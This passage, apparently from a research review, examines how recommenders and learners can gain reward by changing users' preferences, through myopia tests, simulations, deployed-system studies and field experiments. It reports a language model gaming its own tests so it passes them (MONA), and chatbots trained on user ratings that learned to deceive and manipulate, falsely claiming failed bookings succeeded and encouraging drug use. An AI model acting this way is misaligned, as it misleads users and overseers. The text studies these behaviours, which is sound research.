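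A learner may behave well just because it lacks the skill or data to pursue an incentive, so good behaviour is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single components.

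### Two tests of short-sightedness

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers each round, *y*₁ and *y*₂, with no inputs to go on. A hidden state *s*, either 0 or 1, controls how much *y*₁ varies:

y₁ ~ N(0, sσ²),  y₂ ~ N(0, 1),

where N(0, *v*) is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance *v*. The learner's loss is its squared error, so the best guess for both numbers is always 0. But the guess for *y*₂ also sets the next state. If it exceeds 0.5, *s* becomes 0 and *y*₁ will be exactly 0 in the next round. Otherwise *s* becomes 1.

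A constant guess *g* for *y*₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + *g*². Guessing just over 0.5 instead of 0 therefore increases the present loss by about 0.25, but it reduces the next loss by σ². If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that minimizes its total loss over both rounds should choose this worse guess. A learner that minimizes only its present loss should keep guessing 0, which passes the test.

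The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The reward is

R = I(cooperated last round) − ½ I(cooperates now) − ½,

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This gives four possible payoffs.

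| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so an agent that always defects averages −½ a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor of zero, defection is, unusually, the correct behavior, because the designers wanted a learner that ignores future rewards. If the agent cooperates, training has failed to produce such a learner.

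Standard methods passed without any additions. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, kept the guesses near 0. REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it, learned to defect.

### How population-based training defeats myopia

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a network's own training does not adjust. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it works like this:

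1. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, for an interval of *T* steps.
2. The method scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights as well as their hyperparameters.
4. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and training resumes.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the result as a "two-timescale learning system", in which gradient descent works from step to step and selection works over longer periods. Setting the discount factor to zero makes the inner learner consider only immediate reward, but it doesn't limit selection in the same way. Because selection copies weights, it can spread a behaviour directly.

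With this outer loop added, large populations often failed both tests. Selection used only the reward or loss on the last step of each interval, but that is enough to favour foresight. In the dilemma, an agent that habitually cooperates earns 0 on the last step because it has cooperated beforehand, whereas a habitual defector earns −½. REINFORCE pushes every agent towards defection, while selection keeps replacing the agents that have moved furthest in that direction. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator, and with shorter intervals, which let selection act more often.

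Agents cooperated even when selection followed every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns ½, so selection replaces a second agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −½ because it defected in the previous round. If the example continues, both defectors earn −½ in the following round, and selection begins to replace them with cooperators.

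A score from one step thus carries information about earlier steps, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago. Krueger and colleagues separated this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon by using a different outer loop, which trained the agents' parameters on the summed reward of the last *T* steps. This loop produced cooperation only when *T* was greater than 1, so a longer horizon is sufficient for cooperation but does not explain why agents cooperated under the original loop with one-step scores.

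Other kinds of selection could have the same effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists economic competition, along with population-based training, as a pressure that could lead predictors to exploit their own influence. Suppose a platform runs several versions of its recommender for a month, each on a different group of users, and keeps the version with the best metrics. Its choice also depends on how each version has changed its users, even if the engineers trained every version to be myopic.

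### Cooperation through a correlation in the data

To isolate the correlation, Krueger and colleagues removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, the method behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarizing recommender, but with a discount factor of zero. With this setting, the algorithm only keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average but picks at random one time in ten.

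If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so the rewards it has recorded for its usual action are mostly 0 if it habitually cooperates and −½ if it habitually defects.

When a cooperating agent happens to try defection, it earns ½, and its average reward for defection rises. If that average overtakes the one for cooperation, the agent switches to defecting. Each defection now follows another and earns −½, which lowers the average until cooperation has the higher one again. In the runs that failed the test, the two averages stayed close, at about −0.07, and the agent spent most of its time cooperating.

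Three of the first five agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, as did ten of 30 in the full set, and the cooperation lasted in runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues had given the agents a favourable start by fixing the initial state as cooperation and planting one false memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −½. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with a discount factor of zero can settle into non-myopic behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

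### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service to see whether an algorithm that failed the tests would also shift an audience. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type *x* has a loyalty *g*ₓ, which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest *W*ₓ,ᵧ in each type of article *y*. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. If *a* is the article at the top, two changes follow:

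gₓ ← gₓ + 0.03 Wₓ,ₐ

Wₓ,ₐ ← Wₓ,ₐ + 0.003.

The simulation then rescales the user's interests so that a gain for one topic is a relative loss for the others. Users visit more often if they like what they see and less often if they dislike it. They also become more interested in any topic at the top of the page, whether or not they click on it. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

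The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict clicks. Twenty of these learners each ran in a separate copy of the service, and every copy began with identical users. Every ten steps, selection replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. The experiment included 20 trials with selection and 20 without, in pairs that started from the same random numbers.

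With selection, the learners became accurate sooner, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. The audience also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it typically consisted of a single type of user.

A recommender that predicts well might cause more shift simply by showing people more of their favourite topics, so Krueger and colleagues compared shift at equal levels of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the learners under selection caused more shift than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. They infer that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive that selection reveals. The comparison is imperfect because the shift itself makes users easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift.

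The update rules in this environment guarantee drift, so the experiment tests whether selection increases it. The results held only when the audience began as a roughly even mix and its makeup changed faster than people's tastes did.

### Attempts to keep learners short-sighted

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through the copies of the environment, moving to the next copy at every step. When a learner cooperates in one copy, the benefit goes to the rival that arrives next. Because selection compares learners with one another, investing in the future becomes a disadvantage. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

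In the unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, and in every run it stopped Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping did not appreciably change the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies of the service diverge, so the right recommendation in one may be wrong in the next.

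In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt identify two further weaknesses of swapping. A learner eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also match only at the start. Excluding a learner's influence from its score would require comparing each decision against a baseline that starts from the users as they are at that moment. By then, the copies have diverged from that state.

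In a rerun of the simulation with 100 random seeds, swapping learners between environments slowed learning at first, and tastes drifted less. But swapping also kept the learners from fitting too closely to one audience, which made them more accurate, and tastes eventually drifted more than without swapping.

In a more recent experiment on myopia, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also shaped how the model wrote the tests. It learned to write valid tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass.

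Under their alternative, training optimized each step only for its own reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the step would be later. The model did not learn the trick. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on high-quality tests it had not written. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

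The protection could fail if the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, because information about later consequences would then reach the training of a supposedly myopic learner, as it does in population-based training. The method also does not prevent harmful behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

### Drift without an incentive

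In the rerun of the news simulation, the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so their tastes drifted somewhat even under a recommender that had no goal, learned nothing and chose topics at random.

A little arithmetic shows how a myopic recommender can turn such an effect into a large change. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in a topic by a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In the simplest version of their model, each showing of the topic changes the interest according to

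μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) μₜ + b.

Let *k* be 0.1 and *b* be 0, so that each time a topic is shown, the reader's existing feeling about it strengthens by a tenth. As in the paper's simulations, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the reader's interest in the topic. A hypothetical reader starts with an interest of 0.5 in gardening and 0.4 in cookery, which gives click probabilities of 62% and 60%. The myopic recommender picks gardening every time.

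| Showings of gardening | Interest in gardening | Chance of a click on gardening | Chance of a click on cookery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 79% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.36 | 97% | 60% |

The reader liked gardening and cookery almost equally at first and now strongly prefers one of them. At every step the recommender compared only the immediate chances of a click, and it would have made the same choices if the reader's tastes had been fixed. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it therefore does not exploit user tampering. A recommender that showed each topic ten times would also have shifted the reader's tastes, to 1.30 for gardening and 1.04 for cookery, but the overall change would have been smaller.

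The result depends on how people react to repetition. If *k* is −0.1, each showing slightly lowers interest in the topic. After three showings, interest in gardening has fallen to 0.36, and the same recommender switches to cookery. Jiang and colleagues show that interest settles whenever *k* lies between −2 and 0. When *k* is positive, interest grows without limit in one direction or the other, which they call degeneracy, unless it starts exactly at the balance point −*b*/*k*.

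They also simulated a user whose interest in an item moves by a fixed amount after each showing, in one direction if the user clicks and in the other if the user ignores it. The amount varied between items. Each of five recommenders chose five of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps, and all of them caused degeneracy. Random choice did so most slowly. Two standard bandit algorithms, which learn from clicks while still trying items whose appeal is uncertain, were faster, and a recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests was faster still. The fastest by far was a recommender given the rate at which interest in each item would grow. It also collected the most clicks in the long run, so in this model, maximizing long-run engagement favors the policy that changes the user most.

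Combining a growing catalogue with continued exploration helped limit the drift, since degeneracy requires the system to show the same items over and over. Making the well-informed recommender noisier did not reliably help, and some noise sped up the drift because it led the recommender to items whose appeal grew quickly.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, criticize Jiang and colleagues for assuming that every item keeps being shown and that a user's reaction to one item gives no information about similar ones. Their recommender scores items by shared features, as collaborative filtering does, and updates its estimate of the user's preferences only to fit the latest feedback. They assume that the user always likes well-matched items slightly more than the system predicts, and poorly matched ones slightly less, so the user's preferences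 keep moving ahead of the system's estimate as it updates. They prove that the two never reach a stable equilibrium, and in their simulations the chance of liking each item moves towards 0 or 1. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the gap never closes, because the system would catch up if the user's preferences stopped drifting.

Recommendations can shift a user's opinion even if they never adapt to the user. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) includes a simulation in which a platform keeps recommending content at +1 on an opinion scale to a user whose opinion starts at −1. The opinion drifts furthest if the user keeps clicking passively. If the user clicks less and less, the opinion returns to where it started, but the user then gets nothing from the platform. A user who cuts back only when the drift becomes too large can repeatedly return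 to within a chosen distance of the original opinion.

Simulated users are a poor way to test whether exposure to something makes real people like it more. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. They later gave those genres higher ratings, particularly after more than 20 pages of browsing. But language models learn from text written by people, including text about this effect, so the agents may be reproducing a pattern they learned from that text.

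There are also reasons to expect some feedback loops to settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, displays it more prominently if the prediction is high, and retrains on the resulting watch times. Each new prediction is

f_new = (αf* + βf_old) / (1 + δ).

Here αf* is the part of the watch time due to the video's quality, β is the extra watch time caused by each predicted minute, and δ is a penalty on large predictions. If quality accounts for 2 minutes, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty, retraining from a prediction of 0 gives predictions of 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. If β is 1.2, the predictions grow without limit when there is no penalty, but settle at about 6.7 when δ is 0.5. Hardt proves that retraining converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ, however little quality contributes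 to watch time.

This is reassuring about runaway predictions but less so about preferences. The quality term in the example does not depend on what people watched before, so the model leaves out lasting changes in taste. The stable prediction of 4 minutes is also twice what quality alone would produce.

Researchers running simulations can also blame the recommender for changes that would have happened anyway. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from Amazon and Last.fm records and retraining eight kinds of recommender every month. They varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. Each person's consumption became less varied over time at every setting, even when nobody followed a recommendation. Part of the narrowing must therefore come from the simulated users,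 who choose largely among popular items and things they have had before. In the music data, the more often people followed recommendations, the more varied their listening ended up, which a study of the trend over time alone would have missed.

A lasting change in someone's feed may not involve a change in taste either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a system that seldom shows a user some category collects little data that could correct a wrong estimate of their interest. If engineers temporarily show more of that category, the user's responses supply the missing data. Once the system retrains on those responses, the feed can stay different after the intervention ends, even if the user liked the category all along.

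## What is known from real users and deployed recommenders

The simulated users described so far change according to rules that researchers wrote. Whether real platforms act like the simulated recommenders depends on four claims: (1) platforms optimize long-run engagement, (2) a recommendation can alter what people say they like, (3) deployed algorithms change people's preferences or attitudes, and (4) some deployed system does this because the change increases its reward. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. The evidence for the first two is good, field experiments on attitudes have produced conflicting results, and no public study has established the fourth.

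### Training for long-run engagement

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews a series of live tests on YouTube. The system selected candidate videos, and a separate model ranked them for display. The system learned by REINFORCE, with a reward that covered the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. Its training data came from the logs of earlier recommenders, so the videos they usually showed were overrepresented. Engineers corrected for this by giving more weight to logged choices that the new policy was more likely than the old one to make. A second correction accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once.

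| Change tested on YouTube | Effect on watch time |
|---|---|
| Training on data that included some randomized recommendations | +0.07% |
| Weighting logged choices | No significant change |
| Correcting for many videos shown at once | +0.85% |
| Correcting as if YouTube showed only one video | −0.66% |
| Allowing much larger weights | −0.52% |

Every gain was smaller than 1%. Rawat points out that none of the tests varied the discount factor, so the gains may not come from planning ahead. The clearest change was in variety, as nominations of videos from outside the top ranks nearly tripled once the engineers weighted the logged choices.

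Ie and colleagues compared planning with myopia more directly in their own YouTube experiment, which ran for three weeks on a small fraction of users. The two rankers had the same network design and inputs. The control scored each video by predicted immediate engagement, while the planning version used estimated cumulative engagement over a period of days. Because people visit at irregular intervals, the discount depended on elapsed time, so a reward that arrived after a gap of Δ counted for γ^(Δ/c) of its value, where *c* sets the time scale. The planning version produced sessions with more engagement throughout the three weeks. Ie and colleagues reported only engagement, so their results don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

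Spotify has extended the horizon to two months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that aims to increase listening over 60 days. They start from the hypothesis that recommendations matter in the long run largely by helping people form "item-level listening habits", such as playing each new episode of a show. The system works out the long-term value of recommending a show in three steps:

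1. It predicts how the listener will respond to the recommendation now.
2. It calculates how that response would change the listener's history with the show.
3. It predicts how much more the listener would play the show over the following weeks, given the changed history.

Suppose a listener has a 0.5 probability of trying a celebrity interview and, if they try it, will play one more hour of that show on average. They have a 0.3 probability of trying a history series but, if they try it, will play six more hours on average. Recommending the interview is better for immediate plays, but recommending the series leads to an expected 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 hours of further listening, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 hours for the interview. Maystre and colleagues report that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with.

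In one randomized test, the method led affected users to spend 81% more time over 60 days on listening that Spotify attributed to recommendations. This figure excludes listening that users started in other ways, but a larger experiment also found significant improvements across the whole app. The system now serves hundreds of millions of people.

Spotify's recommender is the clearest published case of one that earns its reward through a lasting change in the user. A habit that makes someone more likely to play the next episode is a change in preference in the sense used here, and Spotify designed its objective to favour such habits. But the third step relies on predictions from past listening histories, which would look much the same if the show had simply suited a taste the listener already had.

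New shows have no 60-day record to learn from, so Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, predicted the 60-day result from the first days of listening and revised the prediction as more days came in. Spotify also uses this method in production. Because it is a bandit algorithm, an auditor who looked only for reinforcement learning would miss it, even though its reward extends two months ahead.

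Gains at other companies are smaller. On three parts of Pinterest, Wang and colleagues compared ranking models that predicted only immediate engagement with models that also predicted later rewards. The second kind raised the share of searches that led to a significant action by 0.25%, and sessions with some meaningful action by 0.15% for related pins and 0.14% for notifications. They also rewarded engagement with pins unlike any of the user's established interests by doubling the weight of such examples in training. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. That reward favours broader interests, although showing people more unfamiliar pins could produce the same rise without changing what they like. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest experiment, with about 12 million users in each group. A model that accounted for returns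 to saved pins increased clicks on them by 0.95 to 1.42%, with a larger increase over seven days than on the same day.

A deployed recommender can use reinforcement learning without optimizing long-term reward. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses reinforcement learning to train a recommender called OneRec. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), this training increased watch time by 0.21% in the main app and 0.71% in a lighter version. Matveev and colleagues argue that it aligns the recommender with the ranking model that scores its output rather than optimizing long-term reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training with a learned reward model tended to increase interactions, whereas training with feedback from real users tended to increase time in the app.

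*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a separate Kuaishou recommender that does plan far ahead, optimizing the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a video maker. Kuaishou gave it to 20% of short-video users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper calls highly significant because even 0.02% represents millions of additional active users.

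Planning over a long horizon can also improve a recommender's results through the catalogue, without changing the users. Rawat describes a system at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that uses reinforcement learning to promote new products. Its state is the product's history, and it plans over a limited number of days in the product's life. Page views of new products rose by 8.67% in a one-week test. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a large short-video platform where the system sometimes shows videos whose appeal is uncertain. Ordinary tests often find that this has no effect on engagement or reduces it. Su and colleagues instead measured how it affects the platform's stock of videos, and linked growth in that stock to users' long-term experience.

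### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Laboratory experiments can measure a recommendation's effect on a person more closely than a platform's engagement statistics can. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three such experiments. In two of them, participants saw a recommender system's rating of a television programme, watched the programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the system's. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

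The remaining experiment looked more closely at individual participants. Their own ratings shifted in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the recommender was, so they were not just reacting to seeing a number.

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, tested the role of trust. Thirty people used three music recommenders, which were right about their tastes 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, respectively. Nobody told them which was which. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the participant would like or dislike the song. Participants had already rated the songs, so the researchers could compare each prediction with the person's earlier opinion. After each excerpt, participants rated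 the song from 1 to 9.

Showing people a prediction that they would dislike songs they had previously liked lowered their ratings of those songs by 0.78 points, while a prediction that they would like songs they had disliked raised ratings by 0.55 points. The larger shift is about a tenth of the scale's eight-point range.

People quickly learned to trust the accurate recommender more, but the evidence that this trust increased its influence is weaker. The main analysis found no effect of accuracy on how far the predictions moved ratings. Cheung and colleagues then compared ratings of the same songs under different recommenders, using the 50% recommender as a reference. After a prediction of dislike, ratings were 0.26 points lower with the most accurate recommender than with the least accurate one. After a prediction of liking, ratings did not differ significantly. The study had thirty participants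 and the effect appeared only in the follow-up analysis, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

Someone who gives a song a lower rating may have enjoyed it just as much. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing recommendations graphically distorted people's ratings less than showing them as numbers, but no display removed the distortion. Part of the effect came from the recommendation and the rating using matching scales, which is hard to explain as a change in enjoyment. Participants gave their ratings just after the programme or song, so these experiments don't show whether the effect would last until the next choice.

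Even a brief distortion can affect the recommender. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* points out that distorted ratings are fed back into the system and make later recommendations worse. Suppose a system predicts 4.5 stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise have given 3.5, and the viewer, influenced by the prediction, gives it 4. The system records an error of half a star when its real error was a whole star. It therefore seems more accurate than it is, and it uses the distorted rating to estimate the viewer's taste next time.

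### Field experiments on feeds and attitudes

The best-known experiments on social media feeds have mostly measured political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 40,000 consenting users of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They replaced the ranked feeds of a random group with chronological ones for three months. That group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. The change had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers measured.

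An experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off may not reveal its influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their opinions in a conservative direction on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

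Gauthier and colleagues traced the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative content, and they began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts could still appear in their chronological feeds. Most people in the Facebook and Instagram experiment were already used to ranked feeds, so any similar effect on them could have persisted after the switch to chronological feeds. A lasting change in what people see can be mistaken for a lasting change in taste, but the shift in survey answers on X is evidence that some opinions changed too.

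Researchers can also alter a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or undemocratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension reduced some users' exposure to such posts and increased others'. Feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when exposure fell, and cooled by about the same amount when it rose. The ordering of a feed can therefore affect how people feel about the opposing party, but this experiment does not measure the effect of X's own algorithm, because the researchers chose the ordering.

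Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-style platform that showed real YouTube videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations politically balanced or slanted and found no consistent effect on policy attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations are enough to change someone's politics, but the exposure was short, and a recommender that works over months might have a larger effect.

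Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, came closer to measuring tastes for content. The experiment, which involved millions of users of the Indian platform ShareChat, replaced the personalized feeds of a random group with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because people with a greater interest in such posts used the platform less. When those people came across toxic posts, they engaged with them more. One would expect them to engage less if the personalized feed had been sustaining their interest from day to day, although scarcity may have made the remaining toxic posts more attractive. The experiment also cannot show whether earlier personalized recommendations helped create that interest.

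Some of the evidence concerns the gap between what people click on and what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about posts from their ranked and chronological timelines. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological timeline, and users did not prefer the algorithm's political selections. This is good evidence that engagement can be a poor guide to stated preferences. But because the study compares two sets of posts at one time, it doesn't measure whether the algorithm changed what users click on or what they say they want.

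The weight the null results deserve depends on the size of the experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group. That is 1,600 people per group for a difference of 0.1, and 160,000 for a difference of 0.01. An experiment with a few thousand participants can rule out large average effects on attitudes, but it would usually fail to detect an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation, which could still matter across a platform with a billion users.

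### How different causes produce the same engagement curve

Platforms have far larger samples, but they mostly measure behaviour, which can change for several reasons. Suppose a platform initially has 200 active users and shows each of them ten running videos a week. Half are runners, who click on three of the videos, and the other half click on one. The average is therefore 2.0 clicks a week per active user, and the average chance of a click is 0.2. Clicks then rise to 2.6 a week per active user. Any of the following changes would give that new average.

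| Cause | What changes | Clicks per active user |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed shows 13 running videos a week to each user | 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 |
| Selection | 75 of the 100 non-runners leave | (100 × 3 + 25 × 1) / 125 = 2.6 |
| Habit | Users open the app more often and so see 13 running videos a week | 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 |
| Preference change | The average chance of a click rises to 0.26 | 10 × 0.26 = 2.6 |

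If each change took place gradually, the four curves could match week by week as well.

A record of what the feed showed lets the platform account for exposure by comparing clicks per video shown. But that rate may also rise because the recommender has become better at choosing videos. Rawat describes how Facebook used a reinforcement learning platform called Horizon to decide which notifications to send. The new policy at first performed no better than the system it replaced, then improved as engineers retrained it on data from its own decisions. Engagement in that experiment could have risen steadily even if the users had not changed.

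Analysts have to keep counting the people who leave in order to detect selection. In the example, total clicks fall from 400 to 325 a week while the average per active user rises. Averages can also hide opposite trends among people who stay. Wang and colleagues saw this at Pinterest when they penalized pins that users opened and closed within a second. Home feed engagement improved overall, but longer measurement showed that engagement and retention were declining among less active users. The team then set a different threshold for those users.

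Differences between users also make it risky to infer long-run effects from ordinary usage data. Wang and colleagues found that the median time before people returned to Pinterest was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this observation does not establish cause. Someone redecorating a kitchen might have long sessions and return quickly because of the project, whatever the recommender does.

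Habit is the hardest to separate from preference, because it can mean either using an app more often or responding differently to what it offers. A person who gets into the habit of opening an app whenever they wait for a bus may respond to each video as before, in which case their preferences for videos have not changed. A person who gets into the habit of playing every new episode of a podcast has changed how they respond to that podcast. Counting visits separately from responses per visit can distinguish these cases, but a reward based on total minutes or clicks combines them.

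The most direct behavioural test of a preference change is to show everyone the same items. A platform could insert a fixed set of videos into the feeds of two randomly assigned groups, at random positions that are the same for both groups and without predicted ratings. If one group's response to those videos changes more, better selection by the recommender cannot explain the difference. The difference could still reflect what people have learned, such as which channels are reliable, or boredom with a topic they have just seen ten times. Asking people some weeks later to choose among similar items outside the app would help rule out temporary reactions to the feed.

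### Whether any system shifts preferences because it pays

Separate studies provide parts of the evidence for this last claim. Ie and colleagues compared a planning recommender with a closely matched myopic one, but reported only engagement. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed users' opinions, but compared using an algorithm with using none, so they could not tell whether any effect on opinions came from the algorithm's objective or was a side effect of its choices. Maystre and colleagues built a system that benefits from listening habits, but its engagement results do not show how much of each habit the recommendations created.

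A study that combined these parts would begin with two learners that have the same network, inputs, catalogue and starting data. The first would optimize engagement over weeks, and the second only the immediate response. For the second learner, engineers would have to set the discount factor to zero and also remove later engagement from the training target, since a target can include long-run reward, as the 60-day reward in Spotify's bandit does. They would also have to judge versions of this learner by short-run results alone, because selection could otherwise bring the long-run reward back, as it did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

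The platform would randomly assign users to the two learners and give a third group a feed that neither learner controls, as a baseline. Researchers would measure everyone's preferences outside the app before, during and some time after the experiment, including those of people who stopped using the platform.

They would also need the policies' records. Horizon, for example, logs each action, the probability the policy gave it, the available alternatives, the resulting business metrics and the time until the next decision. Those probabilities let researchers estimate how a different policy would have performed, provided the original one sometimes made the same choices. Before training, Horizon also checks whether any recorded feature of the situation both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. A control incentive depends on the same kind of chain from actions to a feature to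 reward. If a user's recorded interests passed this check, that would suggest that changing them could increase reward, but not that the trained policy changes them.

Even if the experiment found that the planning learner changed people's preferences more, the change could be a by-product, for example of keeping people watching for longer. Looking at which users it changed would give stronger evidence. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender gave up early clicks to polarize partisans but left the centrist alone, because changing the centrist brought no gain. A real system would fit the same pattern if it repeatedly gave up clicks only with users whose changed tastes would bring more clicks later. A system that was only probing for existing interests would also give up early clicks, but it should leave the measures taken outside the app unchanged.

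The effects may be very hard to detect. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating one recommendation's effect on months of listening to estimating one unhealthy meal's effect on lifelong health. They say that even in big experiments, large, persistent changes to recommendations are often indistinguishable from noise. A platform that can put a fifth of its users into a test, as Kuaishou did, could survey the hundreds of thousands of people needed to find small shifts. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension and ask people about their opinions, but they cannot retrain the recommender without its long-run reward.

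## The same incentive in chat assistants trained on user feedback

Outside researchers can, however, train a small chatbot on user ratings and see what it learns. Chat assistants often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer can use these ratings as a reward, much as a platform uses clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and endorse extreme political views when doing so raised their ratings.

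### From clicks to ratings

Developers have usually trained assistants on the judgements of paid annotators. Ratings from users are free, and training on them may produce an assistant that people like more and use more. As with recommenders, developers release a model, collect responses, retrain it and release it again. If training maximizes the sum of the ratings from each turn of a conversation, it optimizes the real-time reward described earlier, because each rating reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

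A recommender chooses among existing items, but an assistant writes its own replies, so it can make up a false reassurance that fits one person's circumstances. Some assistants also have a memory feature that keeps notes about a user from earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained with paid annotators usually has no information about who will rate a reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

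A thumbs-up is a more deliberate signal than a click, but users often give it before they find out whether the advice was good.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Each round of their training had four steps:

1. The model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, each starting from a different situation.
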